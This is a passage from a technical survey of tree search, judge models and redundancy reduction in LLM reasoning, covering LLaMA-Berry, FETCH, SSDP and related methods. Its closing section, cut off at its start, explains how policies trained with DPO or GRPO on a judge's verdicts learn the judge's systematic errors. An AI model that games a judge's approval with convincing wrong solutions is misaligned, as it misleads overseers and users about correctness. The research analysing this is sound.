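Search generally did worse on harder problems. Yu and colleagues also withheld one level of MATH from training and tested on it, to see how the judges handled unfamiliar problems. The table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with search minus its coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points.

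| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

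Unfamiliarity clearly hurt the value model. The effect on the process model was much smaller, perhaps because it was already doing badly. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in its training data and suspect these explain part of its poor performance.

Researchers examined why searches guided by the value model failed, using 64 candidates and a beam of eight. They tested whether each partial solution was valid by having the policy finish it 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH. In 77–89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems, the policy wrote valid partial solutions at some stage, but the value model ranked all of them too low to be kept. In the remaining failures, the policy reached a stage where it wrote no valid candidates.

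A partial solution counted as valid if the policy completed it successfully even once, including when it succeeded by luck. Some of these "selection failures" may therefore be cases where the judge rightly marked down bad reasoning. Still, the proportion is so high that misranking is very likely the main cause.

When Yu and colleagues kept the beam at eight and generated more candidates by increasing K, coverage stayed level or fell. They also tried relying less on the judge's scores by choosing survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. The system then kept a valid path more often on every set of problems, with a gain of 2 points or less on GSM8K and up to about 12 points on the unfamiliar problems.

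In a second test, the policy finished each partial solution once, and the same judge scored the finished version. Using only that score worked better than combining it with the partial solution's score. The judge was apparently better at assessing finished solutions than at predicting how partial ones would turn out. Both tests measured only the selection stage, so they do not show how much the final results would improve.

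Another reason for caution about the reversal is that coverage doesn't measure whether the system can pick out the right answer. A judge that misranks partial solutions may also misrank finished ones, and repeated sampling would then lose some of its advantage when the system had to return a single answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that coverage is the right measure where a perfect check exists, as in formal theorem proving.

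How much a system discards also matters. SCORPIO, whose tree search did well on programming problems, discarded much less at a time, only a quarter of its unfinished solutions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a path it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps its earlier candidates in a tree and repeatedly decides which of them to work on next. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, trace the method to computer Go, where it later became a core part of the AlphaGo program. Each round has four phases:

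1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the system moves down the tree to a promising node.
2. **Expansion.** The policy adds a new node below it, such as another reasoning step.
3. **Simulation.** The system estimates the new node's value, for example by having the policy finish the solution and scoring the result.
4. **Backpropagation.** The system uses this value to update the nodes above.

The selection phase uses a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At node s, the system chooses the action a with the highest value of

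Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how well action a turns out. N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from it. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for actions the search has seldom tried. It shrinks each time the search takes the action and grows slowly as the search takes other actions from the same node. The constant c scales the bonus.

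Suppose a node has had 12 visits. Ten went to action X, with an estimated value of 0.7, and two went to action Y, with an estimated value of 0.5. If the exploration constant c is 1.4, the totals are 1.40 for X and 2.06 for Y, so the search tries Y again despite its lower estimate. If c is 0.1, the totals are 0.75 for X and 0.61 for Y, so the search stays with X.

Unlike beam search, the bonus gives a candidate a chance to recover from one unlucky score. In Go, more simulations give better evidence because each simulated game ends in an actual win or loss. When a language model supplies the values, more visits only give a more precise estimate of how the judge rates the candidate, so the bonus helps less if the judge is consistently wrong.

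How a system combines values also affects how much damage one bad score can do. Wei and colleagues recommend giving each node the highest value found below it when the check is a reliable pass or fail, as with code tests, and the average of those values in noisier domains such as mathematics. Taking the maximum of noisy scores would favour reasoning that was scored too high by chance, as greedy pruning does.

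### LLaMA-Berry: a tree of complete solutions

*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree search around pairwise comparisons. Its models are now old, but the paper describes every step from a single verdict to the choice of which solution to revise. Each node is a complete solution, and its children are revisions of it. The policy is Llama 3.1 8B, used without further training.

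LLaMA-Berry revises one solution at a time, whereas OpenDeepThink rewrites most of its pool at once. LLaMA-Berry uses UCT, with the exploration constant c set to 1.4, to choose which solution to revise. It stops revising a solution once that solution has two revisions and at least one of them scores higher than the original.

The policy then writes a critique of the chosen solution and uses it to revise the solution. In one of the paper's examples, Gerald used to run the 400-metre hurdles in 40 seconds, and a new diet has made him 10% faster. The policy first added 10% of 40 instead of subtracting it, and got 44 seconds. It identified the mistake in its critique, then subtracted 4 in the revision to get the expected answer of 36.

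The judge is a separate model with 2 billion parameters. It takes a problem and two solutions as input and predicts whether the first solution is better than the second. The probability it assigns to "Yes" serves as the strength of its preference for the first. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 7.8 million comparisons from two datasets, one with labels for the quality of each step and the other with labels for the correctness of the answer. When two solutions from the first dataset had equally good final steps, the one with better earlier steps counted as the winner, so the judge was partly trained to prefer well-justified solutions over those that only ended well.

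#### From verdicts to a score

The system records the verdicts in a win–loss matrix M. The entry M[i, j] is 1 if the judge gives solution i at least a 50% chance of being better than solution j, and 0 otherwise.

The system then takes the transitive closure C of the matrix. If i beats k and k beats j, it adds a win for i over j, and it repeats this until there are no more wins to add. Each solution's Borda count is the number of solutions it beats in C, and the system sorts the solutions by this count. It breaks ties between two solutions by comparing the judge's confidence that the first is better with the judge's confidence that the second is.

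A solution's place in this order gives its global score:

Q_g(v) = 1 − (rank(v) − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of solutions. With five solutions, the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Like Bradley–Terry scores, these are only relative.

The system combines the global score with a local score Q_l, based on comparisons with neighbours in the tree:

Q(v) = 0.9 Q_g(v) + 0.1 Q_l(v)

Finally, it updates the parent's score to 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the new solution's score. For example, a parent at 0.60 with a revision at 1.00 moves to 0.64. A single good revision therefore makes UCT only slightly more likely to select the parent again.

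The printed formula for the local score seems to contain a slip. It is

Q_l(v) = Σ C[u, v] / (number of children of v)

where the sum runs over the children u. By the paper's convention, C[u, v] = 1 means that u beats v. The formula therefore counts the revisions that beat the original, although the text describes the result as the original's win rate. A win rate would need C[v, u]. The printed version would reward a solution for having been improved on, and it is undefined for a new solution with no revisions. The local score has a weight of only 0.1, so the slip could change a solution's total by at most 0.1.

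#### One wrong verdict

Suppose the judge compares every pair of four solutions whose true order, from best to worst, is P, Q, R, S. It gets five of the six comparisons right but wrongly prefers S to P.

| Solution | Beats directly | Borda count | Borda count after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | 2 | 3 |
| Q | R, S | 2 | 3 |
| R | S | 1 | 3 |
| S | P | 1 | 3 |

Without closure, P ties with Q and R ties with S. The direct comparisons settle both ties correctly, so the system recovers the true order despite the mistake.

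Closure makes things worse when the judge's verdicts form a cycle. If P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, closure gives every solution an indirect win over every other, so all four tie. The only remaining tie-break, the judge's confidence, compares solutions in pairs, and these comparisons still form a cycle unless showing the judge a pair in the other order changes a verdict. If the cycle remains, which solution comes first may depend on the order in which the sorting routine compares them.

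Closure can help by filling the gaps when the judge has skipped some comparisons. But it cannot improve the ranking if the judge has compared every pair and picked one winner each time. Every indirect win is then already in the matrix as a direct one unless there are cycles, and closure turns the members of a cycle into ties. Guan and Du found a low rate of cycles, but even that rate could matter in a larger pool, since 16 solutions form 560 sets of three.

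The paper's pseudo-code differs from the text here. It copies indirect losses as well as wins, and these can overwrite a direct verdict. For the four solutions above, it ranks S first if P is at the top of the list, but recovers the true order if Q is at the top.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their scores converge to the true ranking as the judge repeats its comparisons. The proof assumes that the judge's verdict on each pair tends towards the truth, so it doesn't cover a judge with a systematic bias.

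#### Results

With 16 rollouts (rounds of critique, revision and comparison), LLaMA-Berry scored 75.3% on MATH and 55.1% on OlympiadBench. The baseline, a majority vote among eight solutions by the same policy, scored 54.8% and 24.8%. LLaMA-Berry solved eight of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with four for the majority vote and two for a single attempt.

These comparisons change several things at once. LLaMA-Berry used twice as many rollouts as the baseline used samples, and each rollout included a critique as well as a solution. It also chose its answer with a trained judge, while the baseline used a vote.

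It is also unclear what the scores measure. Zhang and colleagues define them as the accuracy of the solution that the judge ranks first, but they also equate them with a "solved rate" that could mean coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sampled solution is correct. Coverage seems more likely on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because LLaMA-Berry scored 92.4% while OpenAI's o1, a far stronger model, scored 78.0%. Each question has four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time.

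A comparison that uses majority voting on both sides avoids this problem. With the older Llama 3 8B, LLaMA-Berry got 39.6% on a 500-problem subset of MATH using 16 rollouts. The same model got 33.8% with 128 independent samples, and 38.3% with rStar, another tree search, using 32 rollouts. The gain is smaller but is better evidence that the search itself produced better solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On GSM8K with 16 rollouts, repeated revision without a tree scored 78.2%. A tree in which the policy scored its own solutions got 81.4%, and the full system with the trained judge got 96.1%. On AIME, the tree gave no improvement until they added the judge. Most of the improvement therefore came from the judge and the ranking built on it, although the uncertainty about what the scores measure applies here too.

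### How accurate the judge has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) simulated judges of different quality. Their policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and, for GSM8K problems, short programs. The simulated judge had the right answers but reversed its score with a set probability. They used it for re-ranking, repeated correction of a solution, and a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

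When the judge was accurate 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods, re-ranking and repeated correction. Its results improved sharply at 90%, where it began to outperform them. Repeated correction generally matched re-ranking until the judge was perfect.

They then tested real judges on pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the right one in about 76% of pairs on the two sets of database problems and 94% on GSM8K. The cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they used for the full searches, did so in 67% and 64% of pairs on the database sets and 72% on GSM8K. When they also showed GPT-3.5-Turbo the result of running each program and rejected any program that would not run, its accuracy on the database problems rose to 90% and 89%.

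Even then, tree search had almost no advantage over re-ranking. It solved 66.0% of problems on one database set, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking, and 22.7% on the other, compared with 22.3%. On the second set it took about 263 seconds per problem, compared with 18 for re-ranking. Chen, White and colleagues found that when a wrong partial program received a high score, the search continued from it and explored little else.

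The 90% figure is a rough guide, not a general threshold. The simulated errors were random, and a judge with the same accuracy but consistent biases could be worse for search. The policy was also weak by current standards. A present-day judge would probably exceed 90% accuracy on problems as easy as GSM8K, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on problems hard enough to need a search.

Later work on mathematics reached a similar result with trained judges. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that no tree search guided by a process reward model outperformed best-of-N, although the searches generated considerably more text. Best-of-N returns a single answer, so this comparison avoids the problem with coverage. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the judge's scores for finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.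 Methods that relied on accurate scores at every intermediate step did significantly worse. Yu and colleagues likewise found their judge more useful once a solution was complete.

A test in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some reported gains from tree search do not come from the tree structure. GPT-4o-mini planned disaster-response work by combining tools such as flood mapping and damage assessment. A method labelled as tree search found a correct plan for 153 of 183 tasks, compared with 139 for independent sampling, but the two methods used different prompts. When given the tree search's prompt, independent sampling found a correct plan for 154. In the configuration tested, the method labelled as tree search never used earlier plans to guide later ones, so it was also independent sampling.

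With GPT-4o-mini, a search that built on its earlier attempts did not perform significantly differently from independent sampling. With Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small model, the search found correct plans for 147 tasks, while independent sampling found them for 159 and 162 in two runs. In a separate pilot, choosing branches with UCT and a reward was not significantly better than choosing them at random, but the pilot's 40 tasks were too few to rule out a modest gain.

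A judge model did not solve the selection problem either. In each pool, majority voting passed over a correct plan on 18 to 34 tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then gave a model the tool specifications and had it check the majority's choices. Across the pools, the model corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones.

None of these tests used one of the strongest models of 2026, so they cannot show how well a frontier model would do as both policy and judge. Search has had better results when the feedback comes from running experiments. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model, and the system ran them and used the results to guide the next round. With 80 proposals per round, this search did better from the second round onwards than best-of-N with the same number of proposals. Building on earlier attempts can therefore help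 when the feedback is reliable.

Wei and colleagues similarly recommend tree search for problems with a dependable check on the final answer, such as a numerical checker or unit tests. They report typical gains of 10–40% on such problems over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single solution from its most likely tokens. These gains do not show that tree search beats re-ranking complete solutions. Where the judge's scores correlate only weakly with correctness, they recommend sampling a few complete solutions and either re-ranking them or taking a vote.

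## How redundant exploration is measured and reduced

Tree search often generates many times more text than sampling a few complete solutions, and some of that text adds nothing. Sibling branches, which continue the same partial solution, may contain the same step in different words, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7", and the system then explores both as if they were different. Repetition also happens inside a single trace, when the model restates something it has already established. Noisy judge scores can waste effort even without repetition, because the search extends one line of reasoning, drops it when another happens to score higher, and runs out of budget with most lines unfinished.

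### Why a quality ranking keeps copies

Suppose a beam search keeps four partial solutions. For the average-speed problem, six candidates begin by working out, in different words, that the outward leg takes two hours. A seventh begins by weighting the two speeds by the time spent at each. The judge scores the six between 0.90 and 0.93 and the seventh 0.88. All seven steps are sound, so the judge has made no real mistake, but the beam now holds four versions of one step and has lost the only alternative. A more consistent judge could make this worse, because it would give the six copies nearly identical scores and leave the seventh less chance of being selected by luck.

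Pairwise comparison doesn't remove redundant candidates either, because comparing two paraphrases produces a tie or a nearly random preference. V1-Infer prioritizes comparisons between candidates with similar scores, so it may use much of its budget comparing different wordings of the same step. To remove paraphrases, a system has to measure how similar the candidates are as well as how good each one is.

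### How much of a search is repetition

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured how similar continuations of the same partial solution were in beam searches on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20 continuations of each partial solution, and a text encoder turned each continuation into a vector. Most continuations of the same partial solution had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The pattern also appeared in Monte Carlo tree search, with the larger Qwen3-32B, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

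The similarity figure of 0.95 is hard to interpret alone. Continuations of one word problem share most of their names, numbers and vocabulary, so even a right and a wrong solution may have very similar encodings. Similarity is more useful as a predictor of how many distinct final answers the continuations reach. The rank correlation between the two averaged about −0.5, so more similar continuations tended to reach fewer answers. Similarity among the next steps also predicted similarity among the full continuations, so a system can estimate how redundant a branch will be before exploring it.

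But reaching few distinct answers isn't always a bad sign. The same model got about 90% of GSM8K problems right with beam search, so many of its continuations presumably agreed because they were all correct. On a harder problem, they might agree because they all made the same mistake, and neither measure would distinguish the two cases.

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation erodes the value of extra samples. If n estimates have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

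n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Eight samples with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 8 / 7.3, or about 1.1 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 1.8. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so at 0.9 even a thousand samples are worth no more than 1.11.

The formula assumes that every pair of samples is equally correlated, which is false when samples fall into clusters. Eight samples in two groups of four, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between them, are equivalent to about 2.2 independent samples. The correlation must also be between the values being averaged, such as whether each sample is right, so a cosine similarity of 0.95 between texts should not be used for it.

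The formula applies to averages, and roughly to votes, but not to coverage, which needs only one correct candidate. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, eight independent samples include at least one right answer 57% of the time, compared with 10% for eight exact copies.

### How many different inferences a model offers

A search can explore only the steps that the policy generates. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how many different steps that is. They collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 AIME problems from a range of frontier models, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. One language model split each solution into steps. Another judged whether steps from different solutions made the same mathematical statement, and the system merged those that did. This produced a tree for each problem, where each node is a group of equivalent statements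 and each fork separates different continuations. Choosing another method creates a fork, but renaming a variable doesn't. Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found five errors.

Saha and colleagues used the trees to compare two ways of training a model. One is distillation, in which the model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards the model when its final answer is right. In two of the four comparisons, the RLVR model was the distilled model trained further with RLVR.

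At a fork with two continuations, they calculated each one's average log-probability per token and converted the two values into probabilities P₁ and P₂ that sum to 1. They then took the entropy:

H = −P₁ ln P₁ − P₂ ln P₂

The entropy H is about 0.69 when the model has no preference between two options and falls towards 0 as its preference grows. In all four comparisons, the RLVR model had lower entropy when choosing between different inferences. In three of them, this drop was larger than the drop when choosing between two wordings of the same inference. RLVR had therefore narrowed the models' choice of inferences, not just their style.

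This measure covers only two continuations at a time, both written by other models. So Saha and colleagues also sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and counted the distinct branches. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced 2.3 fewer branches on average and Gemma 3 12B produced 8.0 fewer.

Losing branches would do no harm if all the lost branches were invalid. Mazes offer a cleaner test of this because a move's legality is easy to check. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of 500 mazes after distillation and 13.0% after RLVR. When the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the distilled version's success rate rose to 62.6%, but the RLVR version's rose to only 39.2%. RLVR had apparently taught the model to avoid illegal moves but also narrowed its choice among legal ones.

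The RLVR models were better at recovering from dead ends and stray steps. Qwen3-8B's average probability of backtracking at a dead end rose from less than 1% before RLVR to 15% after. In mathematics, when the researchers inserted a stray step from another problem, all four models were more likely to reach the right answer than before RLVR. RLVR thus seems to make a single attempt more reliable but a second attempt more likely to repeat the first. That weakens the case for drawing many samples from such a model, unless the system varies them.

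### Merging equivalent steps

FETCH, the method in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), merges equivalent steps during the search. After the policy writes a set of new steps, an embedding model turns each resulting partial solution into a vector. A clustering procedure starts with every vector in its own group and joins the closest groups until the remaining groups are more than a set distance apart. Each group becomes a single node in the tree, with the score of its best member. When the search expands that node, it draws on the members in order of score, so the lower-ranked versions remain available.

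The hardest part is deciding which steps are equivalent. Wang and colleagues found that a standard encoder often ignored differences between numbers, a serious fault in mathematics, so they trained it on about 100,000 pairs of steps per dataset. One way they labelled pairs was to swap the two partial solutions and count the pair as equivalent if the policy's probabilities for the following steps hardly changed. This kind of equivalence may differ from mathematical equivalence. After training, the encoder's correlation with human judgments of similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.88 on GSM8K, but only from 0.41 to 0.66 on MATH, where steps are longer and more complex.

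The table shows results for best-first search, which always continues from the highest-scoring unexplored node. "Steadier scores" refers to FETCH's remedy for noisy judging, explained below.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 complete solutions | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
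| With merging | 83.6% | 880 | 38.0% | 2,890 |
| With steadier scores | 84.7% | 2,250 | 38.8% | 7,630 |
| With both | 85.2% | 870 | 38.4% | 3,040 |

Merging cut the number of generated tokens by 64% on GSM8K and 56% on MATH with almost no effect on accuracy. For Monte Carlo tree search on GSM8K, merging reduced the count from 10,700 to 3,030 tokens. Beam search saved only about a quarter of its tokens because it expands a fixed number of nodes at each stage, whether or not they are duplicates.

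Merging also brought the token use of best-first search close to that of re-ranking ten complete solutions, and the search was still slightly more accurate. This suggests that redundancy is part of the reason tree search does poorly against re-ranking. However, the lead is small, the token counts exclude computation by the judge and the encoder, and the policies were weak models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In a further test with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, FETCH cut the tokens used by Monte Carlo tree search from 2,540 to 1,010 and raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.3%.

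A simpler method, Semantic Similarity-Based Dynamic Pruning (SSDP) from *Chopping Trees* (2025), groups similar siblings and permanently discards all but the highest-scoring member of each group. It measures similarity with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder and groups siblings whose cosine similarity is above 0.75. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average number of nodes generated per problem fell from 214 to 31 on MATH and from 79 to 9 on GSM8K. Across four models and both benchmarks, the search was about 2.3 times as fast as the parallel tree search on which SSDP builds.

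SSDP was less accurate than the parallel search in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2 points on average, although *Chopping Trees* reports no systematic loss of accuracy. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, from 80.9% to 75.5%. The paper used that same combination to choose the threshold of 0.75, so an unlucky choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the drop.

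Unlike SSDP, FETCH trained its encoder to detect the differences that matter in mathematics and kept the lower-scoring members of each group. These choices may help explain why the results differed, but the two methods also used different models and search algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### Deciding how much to branch

Another approach is to generate fewer copies in the first place. Huang and colleagues propose a rule based on their finding that similar next steps lead to similar continuations. For each partial solution, the system measures the spread of the next steps as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. If the spread is high, the search proceeds as normal. If it is low, the system keeps only the two steps that the judge scores highest and writes two continuations of each instead of four. With four initial steps, this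 reduces the number of continuations from 16 to four.

A spread counts as low only relative to the others at the same stage. The system rescales the spreads so that the partial solution with the least varied next steps gets 0 and the one with the most varied gets 1, then cuts the budget of those below 0.5. The one with the least varied next steps therefore always loses budget, even if those steps differ considerably.

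A mathematical bound motivates the rule. Suppose the system wants to estimate how uncertain the policy will remain about its final answer after the next step. It has enough samples if

n ≥ ( 2 min(L²U, R²/4) / ε² + 2R / (3ε) ) ln(2/δ)

U is the spread of the next steps, R is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. L limits how much the remaining uncertainty can differ between steps with similar vectors. With ten possible answers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound requires 41 samples in the worst case, but only 10 when the next steps are identical. This supports sampling less where the spread is low, although it doesn't explain why two is the right number. Huang and colleagues chose their settings by experiment.

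They also acknowledge that the assumption behind L can fail when two steps differ by a single digit or sign yet lead to different answers. The analysis does not put an upper limit on the chance that the rule discards a correct branch.

Token savings varied widely. The largest was for Qwen3-32B on MATH, using Monte Carlo tree search guided by the policy's own confidence. The token count fell from about 134,000 to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. The baseline seems to have been unusually wasteful, because the same search used only 63,000 tokens on the much harder AIME problems. With a process reward model as the judge, the saving on MATH was 35%, and accuracy did not change. Beam search with the same policy saved about a quarter of the tokens on most problems. GPT-4o's beam search used 25% to 48% fewer tokens, and its accuracy changed by at most 1 point.

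Li (2025), in *Chain-in-Tree*, asks whether the search needs to branch at all. If a step is routine, the system adds it to the current line and moves on. Li tested two ways of deciding:

- **Direct prompting.** The policy writes one next step, and an evaluator model judges whether the search should branch there.
- **Self-consistency.** The policy writes several next steps, and a model groups the equivalent ones. If the largest group contains at least half of them, the search continues without branching.

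Direct prompting was more dependable. With Qwen3-32B in every role, it cut total running time by 77–82% across two search methods and two benchmarks, and accuracy changed by no more than 1 point. But each test used only 100 problems, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points. On GSM8K, accuracy also had little room to fall, because a single chain of thought already scored 96%, compared with 97–98% for the full tree searches.

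Self-consistency needs several samples to decide whether to branch, and it sometimes added more policy calls than it removed. In the version where one model call did all the grouping, 4 of 14 configurations used more policy calls than the original search. A few problems with unusually deep or wide trees caused most of the excess.

The results also depended on the evaluator. When the smaller Llama 3 8B served as both policy and evaluator in a beam search on MATH, direct prompting cut accuracy from 39% to 27%, below the 34% from a single chain of thought. With Qwen3-32B as the evaluator, accuracy was 36%. Li suspects that weak evaluators approve too many steps and stop the search from branching where it should. Wrongly deciding not to branch is like a pruning error, except that the search never generates the alternatives.

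### Switching caused by noisy scores

A search that merges copies can still jump between different lines of reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave their judge ten correct solutions to each problem and found that the scores varied, especially on hard problems. A best-first search that relies on such scores may abandon a good line of reasoning because the judge happens to score another's phrasing slightly higher.

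One of the two ways they made the scores steadier was to change the judge's training target. The usual target is the success rate of sampled completions, which is noisy when there are few of them. They instead used TD(λ), a reinforcement learning method that blends the final result with the judge's own estimates for later partial solutions in the same trace. With λ at 0.8 and three unfinished stages remaining, the three estimates have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the final result has a weight of 0.512. This reduces the noise but lets the judge's existing errors influence its training.

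The other remedy was to average the scores of two judges. On GSM8K, best-first search with merging had an accuracy of 83.6%. Adding TD(λ) raised it to 84.3%, adding averaging instead raised it to 84.8%, and adding both raised it to 85.2%, all with about the same number of tokens. On MATH, where Wang and colleagues used only averaging, the search without merging generated 17% more tokens, which they think was because it spent more effort on unfinished lines of reasoning. Averaging would not remove mistakes that both judges share.

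### Marking down steps that make no progress

To detect repetition inside a trace, a judge has to compare each step with what came before it, because comparing siblings can't reveal it. *SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to do this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. The judge rates each step from 1 to 5, using criteria that include whether the reasoning is free of redundancy and whether the step advances the solution. If no candidate step is rated highly enough, the judge rewrites the best one.

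In one example, an agent had to identify an artist from clues about her family, including a brief marriage to a poet who had studied engineering. The agent first listed famous people, such as Allen Ginsberg and John Lennon, then searched for poets born between 1938 and 1941. The judge gave this step a score of 3 because the names were only weakly relevant, and rewrote the search to include the poet's colloquial style and engineering degree.

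SRR-Judge's average rating of a trace had a correlation of 0.48 with whether the final answer was right. This is higher than the correlation for the much larger model whose ratings it learned from, but it accounts for only about 23% of the variation. Training an agent on traces that the judge had rated and refined helped raise the agent's accuracy by more than 10 points on average. How much of this gain came from less repetition is unclear, because the ratings also cover the quality of the web queries and how well each step addresses the question.

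*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's verdicts on progress without calling the judge during the search. Before the search, the policy solves 200 mathematics problems, and the system finds the points between steps where the policy is most uncertain how to continue. At each of these points, the policy writes 32 possible next steps, and a judge labels each as making progress or not. The system compares the policy's internal activations for the two groups and stores the differences as "steering vectors", sorted by the kind of situation they came from.

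When the policy later reaches a similarly uncertain point in a new problem, the system finds the closest stored situation, picks one of the vectors stored with it at random, and adds that vector to the policy's activations while the policy writes the next step. The random choice is meant to make the policy's attempts differ from one another.

For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, coverage with four attempts rose from 70% to 83%, while average single-attempt accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. The larger rise in coverage is what one would expect if the attempts had become more varied as well as better. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain in coverage is four problems. On MATH, where ordinary sampling already covered 97.2%, coverage rose by 1.2 points.

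Penalising a lack of progress risks discouraging useful checks. A step that checks an earlier calculation may add nothing new when the calculation was right, and a judge could easily mark it down as repetition, but such steps are also how a model catches its mistakes. Shorter traces are therefore not necessarily better. This also matters for training aimed at faithfulness, which can make traces shorter and more linear.

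### When repetition is worth keeping

Agreement between different derivations can be evidence that their answer is right. Someone who gets 40 km/h by dividing the total distance by the total time can check it by weighting the speeds by time, since two thirds of 30 plus one third of 60 is also 40. A slip in one calculation probably wouldn't appear in the other. A system that merged candidates because they had the same answer would lose this check. Merging by the content of the steps should keep the two derivations separate, if the encoder can distinguish them.

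Even when steps are equivalent, it helps to record how many there were. If the policy writes one step 12 times and another once, the counts indicate which step it is more likely to generate. Majority voting needs these counts, and deleting the copies removes them. A merged node could store the count and add it to a later vote, but the 12 copies shouldn't count as 12 independent confirmations, because the policy can repeat the same mistake. On the HMMT problem, the most common answer was wrong because many candidates shared a false assumption.

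In the same problem, pruning can remove a correct minority. A solution that allows x, y and z to be less than 1 may share nearly all its wording with one that assumes they are greater than 1. An encoder that is not very sensitive to numbers could group the two together, and if the judge shares the policy's assumption, it will score the wrong solution higher and SSDP will delete the right one. Chain-in-Tree's self-consistency test could also fail here, since it stops branching when half of the sampled steps agree. Merging therefore seems safest when the encoder is strict and the merged node keeps its members.

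Variety can also disappear when a system combines its candidates. In recursive self-aggregation, the model reads several of its solutions at a time and writes a new one based on them, and the new solutions replace the old pool in the next round. Singh and colleagues found that pass@N fell over the rounds, so on some problems the pool began with a correct solution and ended without one. A likely reason is that when correct solutions are in the minority, the model treats them as errors as it reconciles them with the wrong ones. OpenDeepThink keeps its top-ranked programs unchanged, which gives some protection, but only if the judge ranked the correct program among them. Keeping the original candidates until the final selection would avoid the loss, but the judge would have a larger pool to evaluate.

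## How models trained on a judge's verdicts learn convincing wrong solutions

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts can pick up the judge's mistakes. If the judge prefers trace B, for example, the policy becomes more likely to average speeds on later problems too. Random errors in the verdicts largely cancel out over thousands of problems, but systematic errors push the policy in the same direction, so it learns them.

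### From verdicts to training signals

Most experiments on this problem use one of two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs. For each problem x, the judge's verdicts pick out a preferred solution y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, usually both written by the policy. DPO gives each solution a score:

s(y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy now assigns to the solution, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β is a constant. Training adjusts the policy so that these scores, put into the Bradley–Terry formula, predict the judge's preferences. In practice this makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, whether or not y⁺ is correct.

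Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from scores. The policy writes several solutions to one problem, the judge gives each a reward r_i, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result A_i is called the advantage. If four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the tokens in the first two solutions more likely and those in the last two less likely. To keep each update small, GRPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%.

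GRPO uses only the score differences within a group, so a judge that overrates every solution equally does no harm, and a group with identical scores gives the policy no training signal. The judge does harm when it overrates some wrong solutions more than the right ones. If trace B is the solution that scored 0.9, GRPO reinforces it, including its mistake, more strongly than any other solution in the group.

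### Approval rises and accuracy doesn't

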